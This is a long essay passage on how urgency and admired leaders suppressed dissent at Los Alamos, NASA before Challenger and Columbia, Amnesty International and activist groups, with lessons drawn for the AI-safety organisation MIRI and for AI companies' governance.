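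The real pressures may not be stronger in every respect. People care more about what their friends think than about what strangers think, but they may also trust friends to forgive an argument. Franzen and Mader list this as an open question. Larger rewards might eliminate conformity on easy tasks and increase it further on hard ones. Experiments that pay people a franc or $20 can't establish the effect of believing that humanity's survival is at stake.

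Deadlines raise a similar difficulty, because a group with ten years left can consider much more evidence than a group with minutes left. Applying the laboratory results to AI researchers assumes that believing in a distant deadline produces the same feeling of haste, and keeps producing it month after month. That is plausible where managers treat every week as urgent, but people may also get used to a deadline and relax. An experiment that lasts an afternoon cannot show which happens.

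The experimenters also told participants what to decide: where to camp, for the scouts, and how much compensation to award, for Nemeth's participants. The experiments can therefore show whether people resist a group or give in to it, but they cannot explain why some newcomers to AI safety barely thought to ask whether anyone could slow AI down.

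## How was doubt handled at Los Alamos and NASA?

Physicists at Los Alamos, the secret New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, and engineers on NASA's space shuttle worked to firmer deadlines than MIRI's. Both groups were very capable, and investigators and historians have examined how they dealt with doubts. The physicists' question was whether the work should go on at all, which is similar to the one MIRI was late to ask. The shuttle engineers faced the narrower question of whether a known fault made the next flight too dangerous.

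### When the reason for the bomb disappeared

Many physicists joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, because they feared Germany would build one first. The fear was reasonable but mistaken. According to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project 2010* (2010), Germany was little nearer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning, but the Allies continued to fear a German bomb until an intelligence mission called ALSOS investigated in 1944.

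Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British team early in 1944. He wanted the Allies to have a bomb so that Hitler would not dare to use one. He recalled in *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay, that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the Army, remarked over dinner that March that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then America's allies. When Rotblat learned late that year that Germany had abandoned its bomb, he saw no further reason to stay and asked to leave. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

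Before Rotblat left Los Alamos, the intelligence chief there produced a thick dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that agents had invented the conversations in it. The chief admitted the dossier was worthless but still told him not to tell anyone why he was leaving. They agreed he would say he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland.

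Rotblat's departure may have had other causes too. *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) reports a claim by Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, that the British pushed him out. Rotblat had refused to become a British citizen, and the head of the British team, James Chadwick, was in a dispute with the Americans over foreign scientists that Rotblat's absence would simplify. Wellerstein, a historian, had heard Brown speak but had not yet read his book. Rotblat himself warned that he had left personal matters out of his essay and that they might be important.

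Rotblat was also slower to act than the usual story suggests. In a 1998 interview, which a reader quoted in reply to Wellerstein, he said he realised soon after arriving that the bomb required an enormous effort, and concluded that the Germans could hardly manage it. He stayed for most of a year in case they found a shortcut. Another reader, Groves's biographer Stan Norris, wrote that Groves tried to limit the spread of the news about Germany to keep the scientists working.

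The scientists also lacked information about the bomb's intended target. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) quotes the minutes of a committee that in May 1943 favoured dropping the first bomb on a Japanese fleet. Asked about this by Arjun Makhijani, the laboratory's wartime historian, David Hawkins, said the scientists had no idea that anyone had considered Germany as a target and apparently rejected it so early. Those who had joined to stop Hitler could not easily find out whether their reason still held.

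Rotblat asked colleagues why they stayed. Most often they said they were curious whether their calculations would prove right, and some wanted to postpone any debate until after the test. Others thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan. A few agreed with him that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought most of the scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it.

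Richard Feynman, who was in his twenties at Los Alamos, gave a different explanation in BBC Horizon's *The Pleasure of Finding Things Out* (1981). He had started work on the bomb because Germany was a danger. When Germany was defeated, it did not occur to him to reconsider, and he called this immoral. "I simply didn't think, okay?" he said. Byers paraphrases him as saying that he forgot his reason in the race against time, but in the Horizon transcript he attributes his failure to reconsider to the momentum of any project on which people are working very hard together. A deadline would add to that momentum, though people can also get absorbed in a problem without one.

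### Robert Wilson's meeting

The question did come up at Los Alamos at least once. Robert Wilson, who had led a small group of physicists from Princeton and was by then a division head, recalled it in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*, recorded in 1982. Some time between January and April 1945, he put up notices for a meeting on the "Impact of the Gadget", meaning the bomb. The laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, warned him that he would get into trouble with the security officers and suggested that it might be wiser not to hold the meeting. Wilson replied that it was none of the officers' business and invited Oppenheimer to come.

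About twenty people met in the cyclotron building and argued intensely about why they were still making a bomb when the war in Europe was nearly won. Oppenheimer came and, as Wilson remembered it, dominated the discussion. He pointed out that delegates would soon meet in San Francisco to organise the United Nations, and argued that if they didn't know atomic bombs were possible, they would plan a peace that didn't account for them. This persuaded Wilson's group because they already suspected that the military would try to keep the bomb secret after the war. They agreed to finish the bomb and demonstrate it.

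Oppenheimer had given them a real argument, and nobody stopped them from rejecting it, but it depended on timing. The United Nations conference opened on 25 April and delegates signed the Charter on 26 June, but the first test was not until 16 July. By then the main reason the group had accepted for continuing no longer applied, so it would have been a good time to meet again.

Wilson later called their conclusion a rationalisation. *Week of the Bomb Wednesday* (2019), a collection of quotations on the blog Word and Silence, reproduces a film interview in which he wished he had walked away when Germany surrendered. He said that leaving "simply was not in the air" and that he did not know of anyone who had suggested it or done it. Victor Weisskopf, who had attended the meeting, also said that he never thought of quitting. Rotblat had asked the same question and left a few weeks or months before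 the meeting, but he was not free to explain why. If he had been, the others would have known that a colleague had quit over it.

### Why did Chicago protest?

The best-known objections to using the bomb came from the Manhattan Project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago. A committee of seven there, led by the physicist James Franck, finished a report on 11 June 1945. They argued that if the United States used the bomb in a surprise attack on Japan, it would lose support around the world, start an arms race and make an agreement to control such weapons harder to reach. They recommended demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place instead.

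Leo Szilard, another member of the committee, then wrote a petition to President Truman. His first version, which appears in *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (Szilard), asked Truman not to use atomic bombs at all in that phase of the war, and 59 people in Chicago signed it. He softened it to win more support. The final text, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), asked Truman not to use them unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the terms in detail. Szilard and 69 others signed it. The signers ranged from the laboratory's assistant director to about twenty research assistants and people with "junior" in their job titles.

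American Diplomacy's *False Dissenters* (2001) argues that historians have often mistaken this conditional opposition for absolute opposition. The Chicago documents are also less radical than Wilson's question because they concern the use of the bomb, not whether the scientists should stop building it.

The scientists at Chicago had more time to think. Byers writes that they had solved most of their main problems, while those at Los Alamos were racing to assemble the bombs. Events after the war support this explanation. By October 1945, with the bombs finished, Oppenheimer complained that his scientists thought only about the social and economic implications of their work. But by then two cities had been destroyed and the bomb was no longer secret, so the end of the rush was only one of several changes.

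Differences in workload also don't explain why Los Alamos produced no petition in July. Signing one takes a minute, and Wilson's colleagues had found an evening for a long argument. *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2016) describes how Edward Teller meant to collect signatures at Los Alamos but consulted Oppenheimer, who told him that scientists had no business meddling in politics. Teller later said he was ashamed of having let Oppenheimer talk him out of it. At the time he gave Szilard a different explanation, writing in *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request* (1945) that the weapons were so terrible that no amount of protest would "save our souls", and that he had worked on them because the problems interested him. He may have been covering for Oppenheimer in 1945, or blaming him afterwards.

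The director in Chicago, Arthur Compton, did not agree with Franck's committee either, but he did not talk its members out of writing their report. He sent it to the Secretary of War with a covering note that, in Byers's view, he wrote to blunt its effect. Whether a leader lets people put a doubt on paper before he answers it may matter more than whether he shares it. Los Alamos did have an eminent critic in Niels Bohr, one of the most admired physicists alive. He spent much of his time there talking about the dangers after the war, and Wilson called him almost the conscience of the project.

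Secrecy explains less of the difference between Los Alamos and Chicago than one might expect. Groves wanted each person to know only his own job, but Truthout's *Thoughts on Making the Bomb* notes that Oppenheimer and others won considerable openness inside Los Alamos because they thought science required it. In Chicago the Army ordered the younger scientists to meet only in twos and threes, but they organised seminars anyway. Secrecy restricted debate more at the Oak Ridge site in Tennessee, where the petition found many willing signers until the military stopped it as a security risk. Many other workers there could not have signed because they did not know they were making a bomb.

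Chicago may also look exceptional partly because of the records it kept. Eilbert (2025) points out in *Nucleonics* that historians of the scientists' protest have relied heavily on the University of Chicago's archives, where Alice Kimball Smith, one of the first of these historians, labelled many of the papers herself. Eilbert also describes a long report that Chicago's scientists wrote in 1944 on the future of nuclear research and industry. Thinking about the world after the war was already part of their work, more than it was for people designing a weapon.

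I think the free time in Chicago helped people start the discussion, and that Oppenheimer's influence better explains why two attempts at Los Alamos failed. The second judgement relies on what Wilson and Teller remembered decades later. Three laboratories are also too few to separate the causes properly.

The Chicago scientists were able to dissent, but the people who could have acted on their petition did not have to read it, and it changed nothing. Szilard gave it to Compton, and it went through another officer to Groves, who held it until August. An assistant to the Secretary of War then filed it as secret, and Truman never saw it. Somebody later drew up lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often gave the dates when they had left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the petition online, thinks the purpose of the lists was retaliation.

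### How far Los Alamos resembles MIRI

The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, and the Army could open a file on a doubter or stop a petition. MIRI has never had more than a small staff, and it had no intelligence officers. It could ask its researchers not to discuss their projects, but anyone who left could publish their reasons, as Taylor did. Something other than force must therefore explain self-censorship at MIRI. A likely explanation is the influence of an admired director, since Oppenheimer changed Wilson's and Teller's minds without making threats himself.

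People at both Los Alamos and MIRI hurried because of a rival whose progress they could only guess at. The Allies eventually learned how far Germany had got by sending investigators there. No investigation can establish when AGI will arrive, so a MIRI researcher had no equivalent of the news Rotblat received in late 1944 that Germany had abandoned its bomb project. But Feynman's case suggests that such news may not be enough to make people reconsider. He knew that Germany had surrendered but did not connect it with his own work.

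Los Alamos also got quick, unmistakable feedback on whether the bomb worked, which MIRI could not get on its theories. But the test on 16 July could not show whether continuing to build the bomb had been right.

### The night before Challenger

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former Secretary of State, to find out why. In its 1986 report, the commission traced the accident to a joint in one of the booster rockets, where rubber seals called O-rings were supposed to keep hot gas from escaping. Rubber stiffens in the cold, and the night before the launch had been freezing.

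Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that made the boosters, had foreseen this. On the evening of 27 January, they spoke by telephone with NASA officials in Alabama and Florida and recommended delaying the launch until the temperature reached 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12°C). The seals had been at that temperature on the coldest previous flight, which had the worst leak of gas past them.

Officials at the Marshall Space Flight Center, who managed the boosters, were irritated by the recommendation. George Hardy said he was appalled by it, though he would not launch against the company's advice. Lawrence Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new rule on the eve of a launch, and asked whether the company wanted him to wait until April. They resembled the hurried scouts who turned on a late objector, but Mulloy had a point, because Thiokol had approved earlier flights without such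 a rule.

Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, went over the evidence again and stopped when nobody responded. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision. He told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then agreed, without asking the engineers, to recommend the launch. In Florida, Thiokol's Allan McDonald kept arguing for a delay. The NASA executives who gave final approval the next morning did not know about the conference.

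Lund told the commission that he was used to having to show that a rocket was ready to fly. That night, he said, the engineers had to prove that it was not, and they could not. Boisjoly described the same reversal, which can decide the outcome even when nobody disputes the facts. When the evidence makes a disaster seem possible but far from certain, neither side can prove its case, so the shuttle flies only if the burden of proof falls on the people who want to wait.

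The engineers had a stronger case than they presented. They had only a few hours to prepare their charts, and did not compare the damaged flights with all the undamaged ones. One warm flight also had a leak, which made temperature look unimportant. The commission later made the full comparison and found heat damage to seals on only 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, but on all 4 of the flights at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones only about 1 time in 300. That figure slightly overstates the evidence, since the investigators chose the dividing line afterwards, but it would have been hard to dismiss. A one-day delay might have given someone time to do this analysis.

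### Accepted risk or schedule pressure?

The commission blamed this partly on the schedule. NASA flew nine shuttle missions in 1985 and was working towards 24 a year by 1990, more than its staff and spare parts could support. The commission also concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their minds to accommodate a major customer.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the same records for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and came to a different view. She concluded that NASA had gradually come to treat a fault the design did not allow for as normal. NASA first saw damage to an O-ring in 1981. The engineers studied it, judged that the seal had enough margin, and flew again. Each safe return gave them more reason to think that some damage was acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She did not find that managers knew the launch was too dangerous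 and went ahead to keep to a date. On her account, Marshall's officials routinely attacked any recommendation that lacked figures, so their demand for proof that night was less unusual than Boisjoly thought.

NASA had already postponed this launch several times in the previous week, which is evidence against the view that the date overrode everything else. But Vaughan's explanation and the commission's are compatible, and she counted the pressure to keep flying as part of the culture she described. The schedule was a reason to keep flying while engineers worked on the joint, and each flight with a damaged seal made the next look safer. By January 1986 the managers may have felt no conflict between safety and the schedule, because years of hurrying had changed what they thought was safe.

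Feynman's daughter told Freakonomics that her mother persuaded him to join the commission by arguing that without him the members would all do the same thing, while he would go around trying to find out what had really happened. In an appendix to the report, he compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little evidence that the next is safe. He found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 flights, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000.

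Before Challenger, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. The chance of such a run was about 79 per cent on the engineers' estimate of the risk, and it was almost certain on the managers', so those flights gave hardly any reason to prefer the managers' figure. NASA got feedback every few weeks, but that feedback was nearly uninformative about the most important question, the risk of losing a shuttle, until Challenger was lost.

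### Columbia and the independent authority

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, on 1 February 2003. A piece of insulating foam had broken off the fuel tank during launch and punched a hole in the wing. The shuttle broke up as it returned to Earth, killing another seven people. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, whose August 2003 report drew on Vaughan's work, saw the same pattern as in 1986.

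Engineers had asked for photographs of the wing while Columbia was in orbit, and managers did not pursue them. The board found that the engineers once again had to prove that the situation was unsafe. NASA had promised to launch a section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and managers had received a screensaver that counted down the days. The board concluded that schedule pressure had influenced decisions, including one to keep flying after foam hit a booster in October 2002. The date could affect what people were willing to call a serious problem even if nobody used it as an argument.

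The board wanted NASA to set up an independent technical authority, an engineering office that would be responsible for the technical requirements and decide on every exception to them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. A shuttle manager who wanted to fly with a known fault would need approval from people who gained nothing from flying on time.

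NASA created such an authority under its chief engineer in 2005, but soon changed the arrangement under a new administrator, Michael Griffin. Engineers at NASA's centres now have technical authority through a chain of command separate from the project managers', and NASA has a formal procedure for taking a dissent to a higher level. This is less independent than the board's design, because each centre's director is responsible both for its engineers and for supporting its projects.

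In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because more foam might come off its fuel tank. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled them. He argued that the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged, and that waiting would squeeze later flights together and put more pressure on the schedule. Scolese and O'Connor accepted this, and Discovery flew safely in July. One safe flight does not show that Griffin was right, but unlike the officials who made the final decision to launch Challenger in 1986, he had heard the objection from the people who held it.

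### What MIRI could borrow

Like Thiokol's engineers, a junior researcher at MIRI who doubted the plan had to persuade people already committed to it. Thiokol also depended on its customer, somewhat as MIRI's staff depended on their director, although MIRI had no contract to lose. Unlike Kwa, who did not raise all his doubts, the engineers objected openly several times, but managers could set their objections aside.

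The shuttle's deadlines were calendar dates, so everyone knew how much harm a delay would do. Waiting for a warmer day would have done NASA very little. MIRI could not estimate the harm of a pause in the same way, because nobody knew when AGI would arrive. Normalisation of deviance also needs a series of apparent successes, such as the shuttle's 24 previous flights, and MIRI's leaders had few successes to reassure them. They were more likely to get used to a lack of results, since slow progress is normal in theoretical research and does not by itself show that a plan has failed.

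An independent authority would be harder to set up at MIRI than at NASA. It holds people to written requirements, such as how much damage a seal may suffer, and nobody has agreed on requirements for a strategy to prevent extinction. MIRI is also too small for a separate department, and anyone it hired for the job would probably be a friend of the people under review.

MIRI could still separate the reviewer from the schedule, as the board did. A donor might pay an outsider to review the plan every two years, with access to the private research and a promise that the report would reach MIRI's board of directors unedited. MIRI could also reverse the burden of proof by writing down in advance what results it would need by a given date to continue. Without those results, the director would have to explain why the work should go on, rather than a researcher with doubts having to prove that it was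 hopeless.

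## How does urgency affect debate in charities and campaigns?

People in charities and campaigns may have no final date to work towards, but they may hurry as much as NASA's managers did to meet launch dates or the Los Alamos physicists did to win the war, because there is always another prisoner or animal to help. Many chose the work for the cause, as MIRI's staff did. If a strong moral purpose and constant haste are enough to stop people from questioning strategy, this should be visible in these groups.

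### A survey of Amnesty's staff

Amnesty International campaigns for human rights worldwide. In 2018 two people working for its central body, the International Secretariat, died by suicide. Gaëtan Mootoo, a researcher, left a note making clear that work pressures had played a major part. An inquiry into the death of Rosalind McGregor, an intern, found no evidence that work had contributed. Amnesty asked the KonTerra Group, a consultancy specialising in staff care, to review how well the secretariat supported its employees.

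For the *Amnesty International Staff Wellbeing Review* (2019), Avula, McKay and Galland invited all 680 of the secretariat's staff to complete a survey, and 475 (70 per cent) did so. They also interviewed 75 people, 13 of whom were former staff. The interviews are less representative than the survey because an oversight committee suggested the first interviewees, who then recommended others, and some people volunteered. Nobody has published anything comparable about MIRI or CFAR, where the evidence comes from people who chose to write.

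Most of the staff believed deeply in Amnesty's mission, and many called their work a vocation. One described a "martyrdom culture" that encouraged people to sacrifice their wellbeing because the work was so important. In the survey, 39 per cent said that working at Amnesty had directly caused them mental or physical health problems, while 47 per cent said it had not. The survey also asked staff to choose their five biggest sources of stress from a list of 38. About a third chose conflicting demands, and nearly as many chose long hours or a lack of time and resources. Fewer than a fifth chose seeing or hearing about other people's suffering.

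Amnesty always has more work than it can take on, and its employees often feel that vulnerable people need help immediately. But this cannot fully explain their exhaustion. The consultants had reviewed more than five similar organisations in the previous five years and thought Amnesty had by far the most staff reporting severe burnout, though they gave no figures for the comparison. If they were right, organisations with similarly urgent missions had treated their staff better, which supports the consultants' view that management was mostly to blame.

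Amnesty's mission made it harder for staff to complain. Many thought some managers used it to ignore their concerns, on the grounds that they should be grateful to work there. One employee said colleagues wanted justice for how Amnesty had treated them but had kept silent to avoid damaging its reputation or its work. The contractor who put up with a manager's temper at MIRI gave much the same reason. At Amnesty, people who complained formally had to go to another manager, often one with little training in handling complaints, and several said nobody told them the outcome. Some staff would not even use the outside whistleblowing line because they expected to suffer for it.

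### Could they question the strategy?

Of those who responded to the survey statement "I feel able to ask questions that challenge the status quo", 49 per cent said they did not feel able to, and 44 per cent said they did. Another 41 people skipped it. Even if everyone who gave no answer felt able to ask such questions, about 31 per cent of the secretariat did not.

That is a lot of people, but "the status quo" could mean a manager's behaviour or the promotion system as easily as strategy. In the same survey, 15 per cent listed being unable to voice opinions without fear of retribution among their five main sources of stress. Neither figure shows how many people had doubts about which human rights work Amnesty should do.

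The dispute over Amnesty's restructuring is better evidence about strategy. Under the Global Transition Programme, Amnesty moved many staff closer to where the abuses they investigated were happening. James Laddie, a barrister who investigated Mootoo's death, found that almost everyone he spoke to supported the idea in principle but objected to how Amnesty had done it, especially the speed. Several thought it should have taken longer, often suggesting ten years. Laddie believed that senior managers had developed a "bunker mentality" and were too ready to dismiss such concerns as the complaints of "old-timers". Many staff told the consultants that Amnesty had consulted them only as a formality.

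Some Amnesty staff objected to a major strategic decision, or at least to its timetable, and the leaders went ahead anyway. This was closer to what happened to Thiokol's engineers than to Kwa's silence at MIRI. But no rival or outside deadline seems to have required Amnesty to move so quickly. The leaders had largely created the urgency themselves, so they could have relaxed it.

Laddie found that many staff distrusted almost anything the senior leaders proposed, and that some assumed bad intentions on instinct rather than evidence. Avula and colleagues concluded that the staff and the leaders were afraid of each other. They borrowed David Allyn's term "mission mirroring" for an organisation's tendency to repeat internally the conflicts it deals with outside. People who spend their days exposing abuses of power may start to see their own director as an abuser. The consultants did not test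 this explanation, but the hostility they described would have made strategy harder to discuss, because leaders who expect staff to attack every proposal can easily miss a valid objection.

### What Amnesty did next

Amnesty International published the review and announced it publicly in *Independent reviews into the tragic loss of Rosalind McGregor and staff wellbeing* (2019). All seven members of the senior leadership team offered to resign, and five had left or were leaving when the BBC published *Amnesty loses five bosses after report on 'toxic workplace'* (2019). In a letter that RTÉ quoted, the leaders accepted shared responsibility for "the climate of tension and mistrust".

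Kumi Naidoo, Amnesty's Secretary General, said his priority was to rebuild trust. He added that these were dangerous times and that Amnesty was "needed now more than ever". The employee who explained why colleagues had kept silent also said the world needed a strong Amnesty "now more than ever". People can use the importance of a cause to argue for reform or for putting up with things as they are.

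Amnesty described its reforms a year later in its *Accountable Now Interim Report 2019* (2020). It had hired an outside company to investigate staff complaints, so managers no longer had to judge their colleagues. Union representatives had joined the board overseeing the reforms. Amnesty had also cut 110 posts to close a budget gap. The cuts probably made some of the remaining staff less willing to take risks.

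Amnesty gave people more opportunity to question its next strategy, which was due to begin in 2021. The secretariat's own offices and programmes sent in 26 written submissions, and other groups inside and outside the movement sent well over a hundred. Amnesty also invited critics to public events and ran an online survey in which 2,881 people could propose statements and vote on one another's. These were improvements on a consultation that staff had thought was for show. But Amnesty listed what it had set up without measuring whether its employees had become more willing to challenge the status quo. It could easily have checked by asking them to respond to the same statement again.

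### Activists who burned out

Paul Gorski, a researcher and long-time activist, has interviewed people from several American movements about burnout, by which he means exhaustion so severe and lasting that activists can no longer be effective. In 2015 he and Cher Weixia Chen published *Burnout in Social Justice and Human Rights Activists*, based on interviews with 22 people. One of them described a "culture of martyrdom", an idea that also came up at Amnesty. According to a summary by The Society Pages, a sociology website, participants in a related study of 14 activists working on fairness in education felt guilty about looking after themselves or even talking about burnout.

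Gorski and two colleagues later interviewed 17 animal rights activists. According to Faunalytics' *No One's Paying Me To Cry*, several of them said that people in their movement took pride in burning out. Their groups discouraged sick leave, partly on the grounds that the animals were suffering more than any activist. A tired campaigner will always be better off than an animal in a slaughterhouse, so by this standard she can never justify a complaint about her hours.

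Yet these activists often criticised one another. The animal rights activists named in-fighting as one cause of their burnout. In a study of 30 racial justice activists, participants had expected hostility from opponents and knew that they tended to overwork, but conflict inside their own movement shocked them, and they often called it the main cause of their burnout. In *Racism, whiteness, and burnout in antiracism movements*, Gorski and Erakat (2019) re-examined the interviews with the 22 activists of colour in that group, who said that white colleagues had undermined their work and taken credit for their ideas, among other things.

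A mission may therefore discourage some complaints much more than others. An activist who says she is exhausted seems to be putting herself before the cause, but she is defending it if she says a colleague is harming it. This fits what Packer and Chasteen found about strongly committed members. It also suggests that moral purpose alone should not stop people from questioning strategy, because a bad strategy harms the cause.

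Exhaustion can still affect strategy. Gorski told VICE that activists feel a "sense of urgency" about dismantling huge systems of power, and can burn out when change is slow. A campaign that loses its members to burnout every few years may repeat a failed tactic because nobody who remembers the failure is there to object.

Some leaders also avoid the subject of exhaustion to protect the movement. Nah reports in *Navigating mental and emotional wellbeing in risky forms of human rights activism* that some feared their movements would demobilise if they revealed their own fears and vulnerabilities. Salamon had a similar worry about her staff at CFAR. In both cases, leaders hid information that others might have needed to judge whether the group could keep up its pace.

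These studies can't show how often urgency leads to burnout or silence. For the racial justice studies, Gorski recruited only people who said they had burned out, so he could not compare them with activists who worked under the same pressure without burning out. The interviewees were also explaining their own exhaustion, and they may have blamed their colleagues too much or too little.

Climate groups might offer a closer comparison with AI-risk groups, since many of them organise around target dates and fear irreversible harm. There is still little research on them. *Activist Burnout Among Climate Justice Activists in Austria* (2025) is an exploratory study of how five people understood their burnout, and it does not establish whether their groups could discuss strategy.

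### How "urgency" became a fault

Staff in many American non-profits call the problem "a sense of urgency". Tema Okun, a consultant who ran workshops on racism, included the phrase in her 1999 list of characteristics of "white supremacy culture". She meant habits found in ordinary workplaces, such as perfectionism and defensiveness, rather than the beliefs of extremists. The journalist Ryan Grim (2023) said on a podcast from The Intercept that anyone in a slightly progressive office would probably recognise the points on her list.

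Jones and Okun (2001), in *White Supremacy Culture*, argued that these habits do damage because groups treat them as standards without naming or choosing them, and that organisations led by people of colour can have them too. A condensed version, *White Supremacy Culture, A Summary*, criticises urgency because it leaves nobody "time" to include others, think carefully or consider the long-term consequences, so the group falls back on its existing norm, which the summary takes to be white. The suggested remedies include being realistic about how long things take.

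Experiments by Pierro and colleagues on groups under time pressure give some support to the first half of this argument. But a hurried group may fall back on the habits of whoever already dominates it, whatever their race, and the experiments give no reason to attribute haste itself to white culture.

In *White Supremacy Culture*, Okun (2021) explains that the original article drew on a decade of running workshops, so it is a practitioner's untested account of what she had seen. The revised article adds fear to the list and cautions against "weaponization", or using the list to attack people. On the accompanying website, Okun also distinguishes everyday haste from the real urgency of fighting injustice, which she thinks such haste obscures. That distinction would be useful at MIRI, where somebody could believe that AGI was close without treating every week as an emergency.

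### When argument stopped the work

Critics have complained that staff used the idea to stop their organisations from doing anything. *Tema Okun's "White Supremacy Culture" work is bad*, an article in the politics newsletter Slow Boring, objects to Okun's view that organisations focus too much on getting things done and not enough on process.

Grim had reported in The Intercept in June 2022 that internal disputes had brought many progressive American groups close to a standstill. One former leader told him that internal strife had taken up 90 to 95 per cent of his time in his last nine months in the job, compared with at most 30 per cent before. Grim's examples included the Guttmacher Institute, which does research in support of abortion rights. It had internal disputes about its workplace in the years before the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, also in June 2022.

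Maurice Mitchell, who led the Working Families Party, a small left-wing party, made a similar complaint later that year in his essay *Building Resilient Organizations*. He criticised activists who saw any compromise as a betrayal, and those who made their own organisation the main place to fight injustice. He sympathised with many of their aims but thought these habits left groups too weak to win anything. Leaders who shared his frustration said that staff could also avoid work by objecting to urgency, for example by calling a deadline they disliked a symptom of white supremacy culture.

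These accounts come mostly from leaders, many of whom spoke to Grim anonymously. Leaders have reasons to describe criticism as a distraction, just as junior staff have reasons to describe a demanding manager as a bully. Even allowing for that bias, the groups plainly still had a great deal of open argument when their members thought the stakes were very high.

One reason may be that staff in the American groups could present bad treatment as an example of the injustice their organisation existed to fight. A complaint about a manager then became a complaint on behalf of the mission, so the leaders could not easily tell anyone to put the mission first. At Amnesty, by contrast, some employees kept quiet about bad treatment because they thought speaking would harm the cause.

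These arguments did not necessarily improve strategy. Much of the disagreement was about race, power and working conditions inside the organisations. These are serious matters, but a group can argue about them for a year without asking whether its campaigns are changing any votes. People at Leverage also argued for hours about one another's motives. The number of disagreements in an organisation is therefore a poor measure of how well it examines its plans.

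People on either side of a discussion can also use the word "urgency" to end it. A manager can say there is no time to talk instead of defending the plan, and an employee can call the deadline oppressive without showing that the group has time to wait. Neither has worked out what harm a delay would do. Asking for a specific delay, such as two weeks to check whether a campaign is reaching the voters it needs, is more useful because colleagues can then compare the harm of waiting with what they might learn.

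### Comparison with the rationalist groups

| | MIRI, CFAR and Leverage | Amnesty's secretariat | American campaign groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Unknown, but for AI perhaps only years away | None for the mission as a whole | Elections, votes and court rulings |
| Who pays for delay | Everyone, including members | Mainly victims of abuse | The people they campaign for, sometimes including staff |
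| Leaving | Harder when home and friends come with the job | Possible, but many felt unable to | Probably easier, with similar employers nearby |
| Results | Hard to see for years | Often visible in individual cases | Visible, though hard to credit to one group |

Amnesty's staff had no firm deadline, but they seem to have felt less free to speak than the Americans, which suggests that firm deadlines are not the main cause of silence. Nobody has surveyed both groups with the same questions, though. A firm date does give a campaign a natural time for review that Amnesty lacks, because staff can postpone an argument until the day after the election. MIRI might have such a date, but if AGI kills everyone, nobody will be left to hold the review, so the institute has to choose a time while the work is still under way.

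How guilty members feel about stopping also depends on whom the delay harms. An Amnesty researcher who takes a day off may be thinking of a particular prisoner. MIRI's staff have no identifiable victim, and they expect to die with everyone else if the work fails. Their guilt is more likely to come from a calculation, such as how many future lives depend on their work. Either kind of guilt can make rest seem selfish. Stopping to review the plan would seem selfish only to someone with a mistaken view of strategy, because continuing with a plan that won't work helps neither the prisoner nor future generations.

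How easily people can leave depends on more than money. Many Amnesty staff could not bring themselves to leave, even when managers bullied them, and one who had left said, "I’m still doing the job in my head." Most of the activists whom Gorski and Erakat studied did not depend on activism for their income, but it was the main work of their lives. Leverage members could also lose their housing and much of their social life. Taylor could presumably have found work outside MIRI, but she still feared that speaking would harm the world. Savings and a good CV help people withstand a vengeful employer, but do much less to ease their sense of responsibility.

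Critics within a charity or campaign can point to visible results. Amnesty can see whether a government has released a prisoner, though it may not know how much its campaign contributed. It has started asking outsiders to help it judge this, but in its 2018 review only 18 per cent of the secretariat's projects reported using outside partners' views. Campaigners who lose a vote have to explain the loss to their supporters, even if none of their employees dared to predict it. MIRI's research could go wrong for years without a public failure to reveal it, so its leaders depended far more on somebody telling them.

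## Do the same pressures operate among AI researchers today?

Wei Dai, who objected to MIRI's old plan for a Friendly AI, thinks heroic responsibility now helps drive several companies' race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He argues that each company feels justified because it is trying to save the world, and that none has asked the world for permission. He doesn't claim that they all got the idea from Yudkowsky, since people can arrive at an equivalent idea on their own.

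Wei Dai also thinks heroic responsibility weakens the institutions that might restrain such people. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, he fought the decision and was reinstated within days. If he believed the board was obstructing his mission, heroic responsibility would have justified fighting back and perhaps required it. Wei Dai would rather rely on boards, courts and informed consent, because people find it hard to overcome their own biases. He worries about directors who feel answerable for the outcome and overrule everyone else, whereas at MIRI the same feeling might make an employee hesitate to contradict the director.

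### What would show that the ideal is at work?

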